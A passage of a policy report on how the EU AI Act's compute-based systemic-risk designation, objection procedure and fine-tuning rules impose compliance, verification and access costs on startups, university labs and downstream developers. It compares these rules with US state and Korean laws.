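# Costs of capability-based AI risk designations for startups, academic labs and downstream developers

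## Capability-based designations and the costs they create

A capability-based designation classes an AI model as high-risk because of what it can do, regardless of how it is used. Lawmakers often use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a proxy for its capability, as the European Union does in its AI Act of 2024. The largest AI companies do something similar under their own policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, each of which ties stronger security and release controls to capability thresholds. Designating a model takes money and time. Besides the company that trained it, startups, university labs and firms that build on other people's models may bear part of this burden through higher prices, more paperwork or lack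 of access to some models.

### Roles in the supply chain

Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A startup fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller dataset of radiology reports so that it summarises scans better. A hospital software supplier builds this version into a product for doctors, and a hospital buys it. Meanwhile, a university lab studies the original model to find where it gives wrong or dangerous answers.

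The company is the *provider*, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as any person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and so does releasing a phone app that contains it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider does not have to be based in Europe. When a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator, which is relevant to universities.

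The startup is a *downstream modifier*. It becomes a provider itself only if it makes a large change to the model, which the Commission takes to mean a change that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The hospital supplier is an *integrator*, meaning it builds a product on another party's model without changing the model. The Act's term is "downstream provider", which is easy to misread because the firm provides an AI system, not a model. Its duties depend on the product. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives the example of a medical-device company that embeds a diagnostic model in a decision-support tool. If the tool counts as high-risk, the company must run a risk-management process, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and put the tool through a conformity assessment. The hospital, a "deployer" under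 the Act, must supervise the tool in use and keep its logs for at least six months.

The university lab is a user of the model. The Act's duties for model providers do not apply to it as long as it only studies models that others have made, and its main interest is in getting access to the model at all.

One firm can hold several of these roles. Teichmann notes that a large technology company may train a model, build the product and use it, while in open-source development a different actor may handle each step. The large company can settle internally what smaller firms have to settle through contracts and document exchange.

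### Classing a use and classing a model

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it meant to regulate uses of AI. A tool that screens job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not, however similar the technology. The law keeps these use-based rules, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. A firm that builds such a tool knows whether the strict duties apply because it chose the tool's purpose.

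General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because the same model may underlie the recruitment tool, the spam filter and the hospital product. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces this objection to a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Uuk is an interested party, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which was among those that raised the objection. The member states agreed on some duties for general-purpose systems in late 2022, the European Parliament proposed a tiered regime in June 2023, and negotiators settled the present rules that December.

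The Act therefore classifies systems by use and, separately, models by capability. A *systemic-risk model* is a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. This presumption applies regardless of the model's intended use. A provider that can foresee exceeding the threshold may have to notify the Commission before training ends, when there are no customers or products. Both classifications can also apply to the same product. The hospital tool may be high-risk because of its medical use and also contain a systemic-risk model, in which case the supplier is responsible for the tool and the upstream company is responsible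 for the model.

The safety argument for designating models rests on how severe the worst harms could be and how widely a single model can be used. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, though they add that experts disagree on the probability. Uuk gives large-scale cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats as examples of what the EU's upper tier is meant to address. When thousands of products share one model, it also makes sense to check the model itself once for dangerous abilities.

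### Why computation stands in for capability

Regulating capability would be more direct than regulating computation. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. By then the model may have done harm, or someone may have stolen it. Developers can estimate how much computation they will use beforehand, because they have to reserve the hardware.

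It is also a single number. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of a model's parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of training examples:

training compute ∝ parameters × training examples

Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so doubling both takes about four times the computation. Larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable, and a compute threshold lets the regulator set one threshold instead of separate ones for parameters and data. The European Commission still calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" and leaves open the option of changing the method.

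A legislature could use a different kind of threshold. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish thresholds based on the developer (such as headcount), the cost of development (such as compute), the model's test results and its impact (such as the number of commercial users). The choice affects who pays. A headcount threshold exempts a small team however capable its model is. A threshold based on test results would cover a small team with a dangerous model, but every developer near the threshold would have to pay for testing to learn whether it was covered. A compute threshold is cheap to check and exempts anyone who cannot afford an enormous training run, including most startups and nearly all universities.

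The threshold is convenient, but it misclassifies models in both directions. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says it may be both too wide and too narrow. As training runs grow, more models cross a threshold that lawmakers meant for the few most powerful. A small "student" model can also gain many of the abilities of a larger "teacher" by distillation (training on the teacher's outputs), but the computation used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a developer can get frontier performance from a model below the threshold by using more computation each time the model answers, and it would keep the threshold only as a first screen at the training stage. When a model crosses the threshold without being especially capable, its provider faces costs that bring little gain in safety. If a dangerous model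 stays below the threshold, its provider avoids those costs and the public carries the risk.

### The two tiers of duties

Article 53 of the Act applies to all providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many different products. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. The table combines the wording of the European Commission's *Article 53* page with the description of systemic-risk models in its *General FAQ*.

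| Duty | Article | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the authorities on request | 53(1)(a) | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Information for firms that integrate the model | 53(1)(b) | Same |
| Representative in the EU | 54 | Same, but only providers outside the EU |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | 53(1)(c) | All providers |
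| Public summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | All providers |
| Notice to the Commission | 52 | Providers of systemic-risk models |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | 55(1)(a) | Same |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | Same |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | 55(1)(c) | Same |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | 55(1)(d) | Same |

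Providers in the lower tier mostly have to write documentation, while those in the upper tier also have continuing work. The European Commission expects them to assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, which it counts from the start of the main training run. Releasing a model under an open-source licence exempts a provider from two of the Article 53 duties and from appointing an EU representative, but these exemptions do not apply to models in the upper tier.

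Providers in either tier can follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that don't follow it must explain their own methods and may get more requests for information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the guidelines, a provider that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025 will also receive "particular consideration", so a newcomer to the upper tier can expect some leniency but not an exemption.

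Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is €15 million for any firm with a turnover below €500 million. For a startup with a turnover of €5 million, that is three years' revenue. The Commission considers the circumstances before setting a fine, so the actual amount may be lower, but the maximum is far larger relative to turnover for a small firm than for a large one.

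The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's use-based duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. In the hospital chain, the company that trained the model therefore already faces enforcement, while the supplier has until 2028 to prepare. In the preamble, lawmakers acknowledge a compliance burden "heavier than expected", but they attribute it to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities for high-risk systems, so the passage is not evidence of what designating a model costs.

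### Three kinds of cost

*Compliance costs* are the money and staff time spent on the documents, processes and security a designation requires. The company in the example pays an engineer and a lawyer to write the technical documentation and revise it whenever the model changes.

*Verification costs* are the costs of producing evidence about what a model can and cannot do. A company might hire outside specialists to test whether its model helps people write malicious software. A provider that disputes the presumption that its model is one of the most advanced also needs such evidence, because it bears the burden of rebuttal. The European Commission accepts that the market for outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. A small provider may therefore pay for a test without knowing how much weight the result will carry.

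*Access costs* are what legitimate users lose when a provider withholds a designated model, delays it, filters its answers or restricts it to vetted applicants. If the university lab wants to study how the model handles questions about pathogens and a filter blocks all such questions, the lab has to apply for special access or use a weaker model. This loss does not appear in any company's accounts. It is also harder to trace to the law, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks but largely lets them choose how, and does not require them to shut researchers out. Slaughter and May think some providers may delay or withhold features in Europe, but they link this to the Act's wide reach over foreign companies, so their view is at best indirect evidence about designation.

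### Who must pay and who does pay

*Legal incidence* concerns who must meet a duty by law, and *economic incidence* concerns who ends up worse off because of it. The distinction comes from the study of taxes. A shop hands over the sales tax, but its customers pay it to the extent that the shop can raise its prices. For a small cost on each unit sold in a competitive market, the textbook result is

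buyers' share = e_S / (e_S + e_D)

where e_S and e_D measure how strongly the quantities that sellers offer and buyers want respond to price. With e_S at 2 and e_D at 0.5, buyers bear 80% of the cost. Buyers who can easily switch to something else have a high e_D and bear little.

The formula suits costs that grow with use, such as a safety filter that runs on every request. It suits most duties in the table less well, because documentation costs about the same for a hundred customers as for a million. A fixed cost does not change a provider's most profitable price, so at first it reduces profit. Customers can end up paying for it later if firms that cannot cover it leave the market or never enter, and the remaining firms can charge more.

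Legislators can choose who owes a duty in law (its legal incidence). Teichmann argues that they should assign duties according to control, among other principles, so that whoever designs a model is responsible for its design and whoever deploys it is responsible for the setting in which it is used. Legislators have much less say over who bears the cost of a duty (its economic incidence), which can pass up the supply chain as well as down. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers of AI systems to add machine-detectable marks to AI-generated content. The rule does not bind model providers, but Slaughter and May report that system providers are pressing them to supply the marking tools. The marking duty does not depend on designation, but the same bargaining can happen over any duty that one party owes and another is better placed to meet.

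Some of what a provider spends saves money for downstream developers. Article 53 requires the provider to give integrators the information the hospital supplier needs for its own risk assessment, and good documentation may spare the supplier weeks of testing. If the documentation is thin, the supplier may pay for it twice, in the price of the model and in its own tests.

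## How a model is designated and how its provider can object

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model enters the upper tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model meets the first condition once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider is responsible for estimating the compute, notifying the Commission and supplying any evidence that the presumption is wrong.

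### Estimating compute and notifying the Commission

The provider has to make its estimate before the main training run starts. It may use any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. In its 2025 guidelines the European Commission describes two. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. The other method suits large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text:

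training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. This gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

Besides the main training run, a provider must count the computation used for its own fine-tuning and for generating any synthetic training data that it keeps private. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. Operations at low numerical precision, which newer chips perform faster, count the same as any others.

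If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before training has begun. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the model's compute, because later fine-tuning can take it over the threshold. A provider that fails to notify the Commission when required can be fined. The Commission can still designate the model, and the duties then date back to when it crossed the threshold.

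All this depends on honest reporting, and even an honest provider could, within the error margin, report a figure just under 10^25 when the true figure is as high as 1.3 × 10^25. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about compute and test results.

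### Objecting to the presumption

A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can send its arguments with the notice. The arguments must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026. The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that it has them but presents no systemic risk for another reason specific to the model.

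The provider has to produce the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission expects benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, forecasts of them, for instance extrapolated from smaller training runs. It also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and techniques, the tools the model will use and how much text it can process at once. A company that has already trained a family of similar models can base its forecast on their results, while a newcomer may have to pay for extra experiments.

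The Commission considers a model's test results and how far its compute exceeds the threshold when judging whether it is among the most advanced. It compares the model with others at the time of the notice, so a model needs more capability to qualify as the field progresses. An objection that would have failed in 2023 may therefore succeed now, even for a model with the same compute.

A provider can't avoid the upper tier by objecting that its model has safeguards. Suppose a startup's model can write malicious software, but the startup has added filters that block nearly all such requests. The Commission's position is that the model still poses the risk and that the startup must keep assessing and managing it. The startup can use the filters to meet its duty to mitigate risks.

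An objection does not suspend the duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition and continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, with no relief for the earlier period. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A small firm with a good case therefore has to either spend money on duties that may soon end or neglect them and risk a fine if its objection fails.

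Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. If the Commission accepts the arguments, it can still reverse that decision or designate the model later on other grounds. The provider must also notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

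### Designation by decision

A model below the threshold is designated only if the Commission acts, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act cover the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute, kinds of input and output, performance on tests (including its autonomy and access to tools), reach in the EU market and number of registered end-users.

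The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market through its reach if the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That presumption settles only the criterion on reach, and under Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission must base its decision on an overall assessment of the criteria. A startup that reaches 10,000 such users does not have to notify anyone and does not enter the upper tier unless the Commission decides that it should.

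The number still matters because a cheap, popular model could reach it with very little training compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach and considers risks that grow with it, such as bias in a widely used model. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published it alongside studies of compute, generality and capability as other possible ways to classify models. The Commission does not seem to be in a hurry to develop the criteria. An internal note from February put systemic-risk criteria among the items it had "de-prioritised", according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

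When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties begin on the day it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. It might, for example, point out that newer models have overtaken its own. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. For a startup with one main product, that could be a large part of the model's commercial life.

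### How the threshold reaches smaller firms

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is fixed while computation gets cheaper, so each new generation of hardware brings it within reach of more firms. A worked example in the Commission's guidelines uses Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 18.5 million chip-hours. A newer chip that performs 10^15 useful operations per second needs about 2.8 million, which would cost $11 million at an illustrative rental price of $4 an hour. A well-funded startup can afford that. Newer chips cost more to rent, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in hours.

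The largest developers have meanwhile moved far beyond it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts growth in training compute at 4.6 times a year. At that pace, a threshold equal to the largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run about 18 months later.

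Mistral, a French company and one of Europe's main competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, shows what this means for a smaller developer. According to StartupCafe, a Romanian business site, it trained its Mistral Large 4 model for two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell graphics processors. Mistral's reported figures do not include total compute, but the Commission's hardware formula gives an estimate. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds. If each processor performed 10^15 useful operations per second on average, the total is

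4,000 × (5.2 × 10^6) × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about twice the threshold. The assumed rate of 10^15 combines H and U in the formula and corresponds to roughly 40% of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision, which is plausible for a large training run. The estimate also assumes all the processors ran for the whole two months. To stay below 10^25 FLOP, they would have had to average less than about 4.8 × 10^14 useful operations per second, around half the assumed rate. Any earlier synthetic data generation or later fine-tuning would raise the total. The model therefore probably exceeds the threshold, but the estimate is too rough to say by how much.

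Mistral Large 4 used about a twentieth of Grok-3's compute, so it is hardly among the largest models. Mistral accepts that it trails the most advanced systems in some areas, including programming, which would help an objection. But the company also describes it as one of the world's most capable open models and promotes it for cybersecurity, where the EU is particularly worried about systemic risk. The Commission could reasonably decide the case either way.

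Mistral is smaller than its rivals, but it raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion, so it can afford lawyers and test engineers that a ten-person startup cannot. It may also have had models in the upper tier before. Epoch AI estimates that two of its earlier models, Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, used 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, though it gives both estimates a low precision rating. If the estimates are right, Mistral would not qualify for the leniency the Commission has promised newcomers.

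### Counts and forecasts

Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models that Epoch estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Epoch believes another 22 are below that threshold but cannot rule out that they reach it. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

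Two forecasts cover later years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the EU's threshold and one ten times higher, giving medians with 90% confidence intervals. Epoch AI forecasts the number of "notable" models above the higher threshold, with ranges running from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
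|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

These are counts of models, but the duties fall on providers. The 33 models on Epoch's list come from twelve developers, including Google, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, and some of them may not offer those models in the EU. A rising count may therefore mean that the same large companies are releasing more models. This would add to the work of the companies and the AI Office, because each model needs its own risk assessment, but it would not by itself show that the rules are reaching smaller firms. The number of developers would be a better indicator of that, and neither forecast includes it.

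### The dispute over raising the threshold

Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole law. The Commission also mentions adding further thresholds in its December 2024 questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*.

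Some of the strongest support for a change comes from the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety & Security Chapter. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that the threshold may soon fail to single out the most advanced models, which the Act's definition requires it to do. They suggest a new threshold, a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, criteria based on capability, and a public statement of enforcement priorities.

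Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany have wanted a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. LexisNexis reports that the Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi found in April 2026 that it had still not committed to a change.

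Since then, the Commission has concentrated on enforcing the existing rules. Since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content, a duty that applies in both tiers. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The AI Board, through which member states coordinate on the Act, reviewed technological developments on 18 November, but Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no proposal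 on the threshold. No delegated act appears to have changed the threshold by late November.

The main argument against raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold is that developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) says that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers) undermine compute thresholds. Distillation and extra computation when answering already let some capable models stay below the threshold, and raising it would let more of them escape the presumption.

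This argument has limits, because a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP avoids the presumption whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would affect only models between the two, such as Mistral Large 4 on the estimate above, by reversing the burden of proof. At present, the provider must show that its model is not among the most advanced. Under the higher threshold, the Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the provider's duties would begin only once the Commission had informed it of the decision.

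Such a delay matters most for open-weight models, because a provider cannot recall copies already downloaded. It also makes the outcome depend on how many models the AI Office can examine. The experts who drafted the safety chapter recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and said that nobody there was assigned to track frontier developments.

A faster objection procedure would give smaller firms much of the relief they want from a higher threshold while still requiring them to tell the Commission what they are training. Setting a deadline for the Commission's decision and suspending some of the duties until then would address the main problem with the current procedure. But every objection would still need a proper assessment, and if 165 models exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning project, the AI Office could spend much of its time assessing models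 that don't warrant designation. That workload is a good reason to raise the threshold eventually, provided the Commission can quickly designate dangerous models below it.

### Laws that also consider the developer's size

The AI Act classifies models in the same way regardless of the provider's size. The Code of Practice allows small and medium-sized firms to comply in simplified ways, but they still have the duties. Three laws elsewhere combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size, but use the size test for different purposes.

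California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold don't have to do this, but must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

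New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet further criteria on technology and risk, and small developers are not exempt. A separate rule uses revenue and user numbers to determine which foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

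| Law | Compute threshold (operations) | Size test | What the size test decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None for classification | Not applicable |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Who must publish a risk framework and meet the other fuller duties |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Who must meet the fuller duties |
| Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further criteria | Worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or 1 million daily users in Korea | Which foreign companies need a Korean representative |

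For most startups, the higher compute threshold matters more than the revenue test. On the estimate above, Mistral Large 4 used about a fifth of the compute that triggers the American and Korean duties, so Mistral would not owe them for this model whatever its revenue. At the illustrative price used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, which few young companies can spend. The revenue test helps those that can, and their number will grow as compute becomes cheaper.

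The drawback is that revenue measures a company's ability to pay rather than the danger of its model. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train one of the world's most capable models before it sells anything. In California, it would have to produce the release report and incident reports but not the risk framework. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company can also keep the lighter duties for months after its revenue passes $500 million.

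New York's legislature initially chose a test that would have covered such a laboratory. The bill it passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also included models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. A spending test is harder on startups with large investors and small sales, but it reflects the scale of what a developer is building more closely than a revenue test does.

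## When fine-tuning makes a developer a regulated provider

A startup can become a provider under the AI Act by modifying someone else's model. The Act does not specify how large the modification must be. Its recitals state only that fine-tuning can produce a new model and that the modifier's duties should then be limited to the modification. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a threshold based mainly on compute. Nearly all fine-tuners fall below this threshold, but the few who cross it face very different duties depending on which model they modified.

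### The one-third rule

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its FAQ, the European Commission presents this as a plain rule that catches modifiers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines, however, call for a case-by-case assessment, so a smaller modification could in principle count too.

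The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Under a fixed threshold, a developer adapting a large model would reach the limit with less data than one adapting a small model.

Suppose the radiology startup fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula for dense models, training the original took

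6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The startup trains the model on a billion more tokens, or about three million radiology reports of 300 tokens each. This takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the original compute. To reach a third of the original compute, the startup would need 5 trillion tokens, far more than it could collect from radiology reports. At the illustrative rental price of $4 per chip-hour used earlier, its fine-tuning costs about $470, and reaching that threshold would cost about $2.3 million.

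The rule applies to modifiers that are separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's API (an interface for using the model remotely), the provider may keep control of the trained parameters, or weights. The Commission thinks this control may be important in deciding whether the customer or the provider has modified the model.

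A startup can also become a model's provider without reaching the compute threshold. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. A startup's status can therefore depend on the original model's licence as well as on its own compute.

### When the original's compute is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use the threshold for that model's tier instead. The cutoff for becoming a provider is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

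The table shows the effect on the 70-billion-parameter model, if its developer had kept the number of training tokens secret, and on a hypothetical systemic-risk model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The costs are calculated at the same illustrative rental price.

| Original model | A third of its true compute | Fallback line | How much lower the fallback is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP ($2.3 million) | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP ($37,000) | 63 times |
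| Systemic-risk model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP ($185 million) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ($3.7 million) | 50 times |

For any original model above the compute threshold for its tier, the fallback is lower than a third of its actual training compute. If the original provider doesn't disclose that figure, a modifier may therefore become a provider after a far smaller change. A startup can easily spend $37,000 on fine-tuning, and a well-funded one can spend $3.7 million.

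The original provider has little reason to tell a modifier how much compute it used in training. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers must document training compute for the authorities, but the list of information for downstream firms does not include it. A modifier could try to rely on an outside estimate, such as one from Epoch AI, though the guidelines do not settle whether this is allowed or required. Providers already record the figure for the AI Office, so requiring them to share it with modifiers would solve the problem at almost no cost.

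### What the modifier owes

A developer that modifies an ordinary model enough to become a provider takes on limited duties. It must document its changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. It also needs an EU representative if it is based outside the EU, and the open-source exemptions apply to it as they do to other providers.

If the original is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the upper-tier duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. There is no intermediate stage, so a firm that uses 34% of the original compute instead of 33% goes from having no model duties to having the same ones as the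 original provider.

A modifier can also enter the upper tier by building on a model from the lower tier. Under the guidelines' annex, a provider that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them in its own total. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 3 × 10^24, the modifier has used more than a third of the original compute and the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the law presumes that the new model poses systemic risk.

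If the modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, however, the total still exceeds 10^25 but the modification is below a third of the original model's compute. The modifier is then not a provider on the compute indicator, and the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold. The same gap exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's consultation draft of April 2025 would have closed it by also covering modifiers whose work first took the combined compute over 10^25, as Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* describes. The final guidelines omit that rule, although the Commission could still argue that such a modification is significant for other reasons.

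### Counting reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Whether a modifier has crossed the threshold can depend on which compute is counted. For models without systemic risk, the annex counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For models with systemic risk, and for determining whether a model poses systemic risk, it uses the broader count described earlier, which includes compute used to generate private synthetic data.

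The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the compute in many modifications. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, and training then adjusts its parameters to favour the successful ones. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts under both definitions. Generating the attempts resembles generating private synthetic data, so that compute probably counts under the broad definition, but it is unclear whether it counts under the narrow one. The annex excludes the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts.

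Counting the compute used to generate training attempts, as well as the compute used to train on them, can raise the total substantially. As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. If a developer trains on every attempt, including generation raises the count from 6 to 8. If it generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, the count rises from 6 to 26. A modification equal to 10% of the original model's compute when only training counts would then equal 43% when generation counts too, assuming the original's figure stays the same. A small firm near the threshold needs to know which definition applies before it plans its training.

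### A modification that appears to have crossed the line

In July 2025, the Commission called the criterion "primarily forward-looking" and expected few modifications to meet it at first. A likely example is Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes an AI coding tool, released in March 2026. Cursor soon confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

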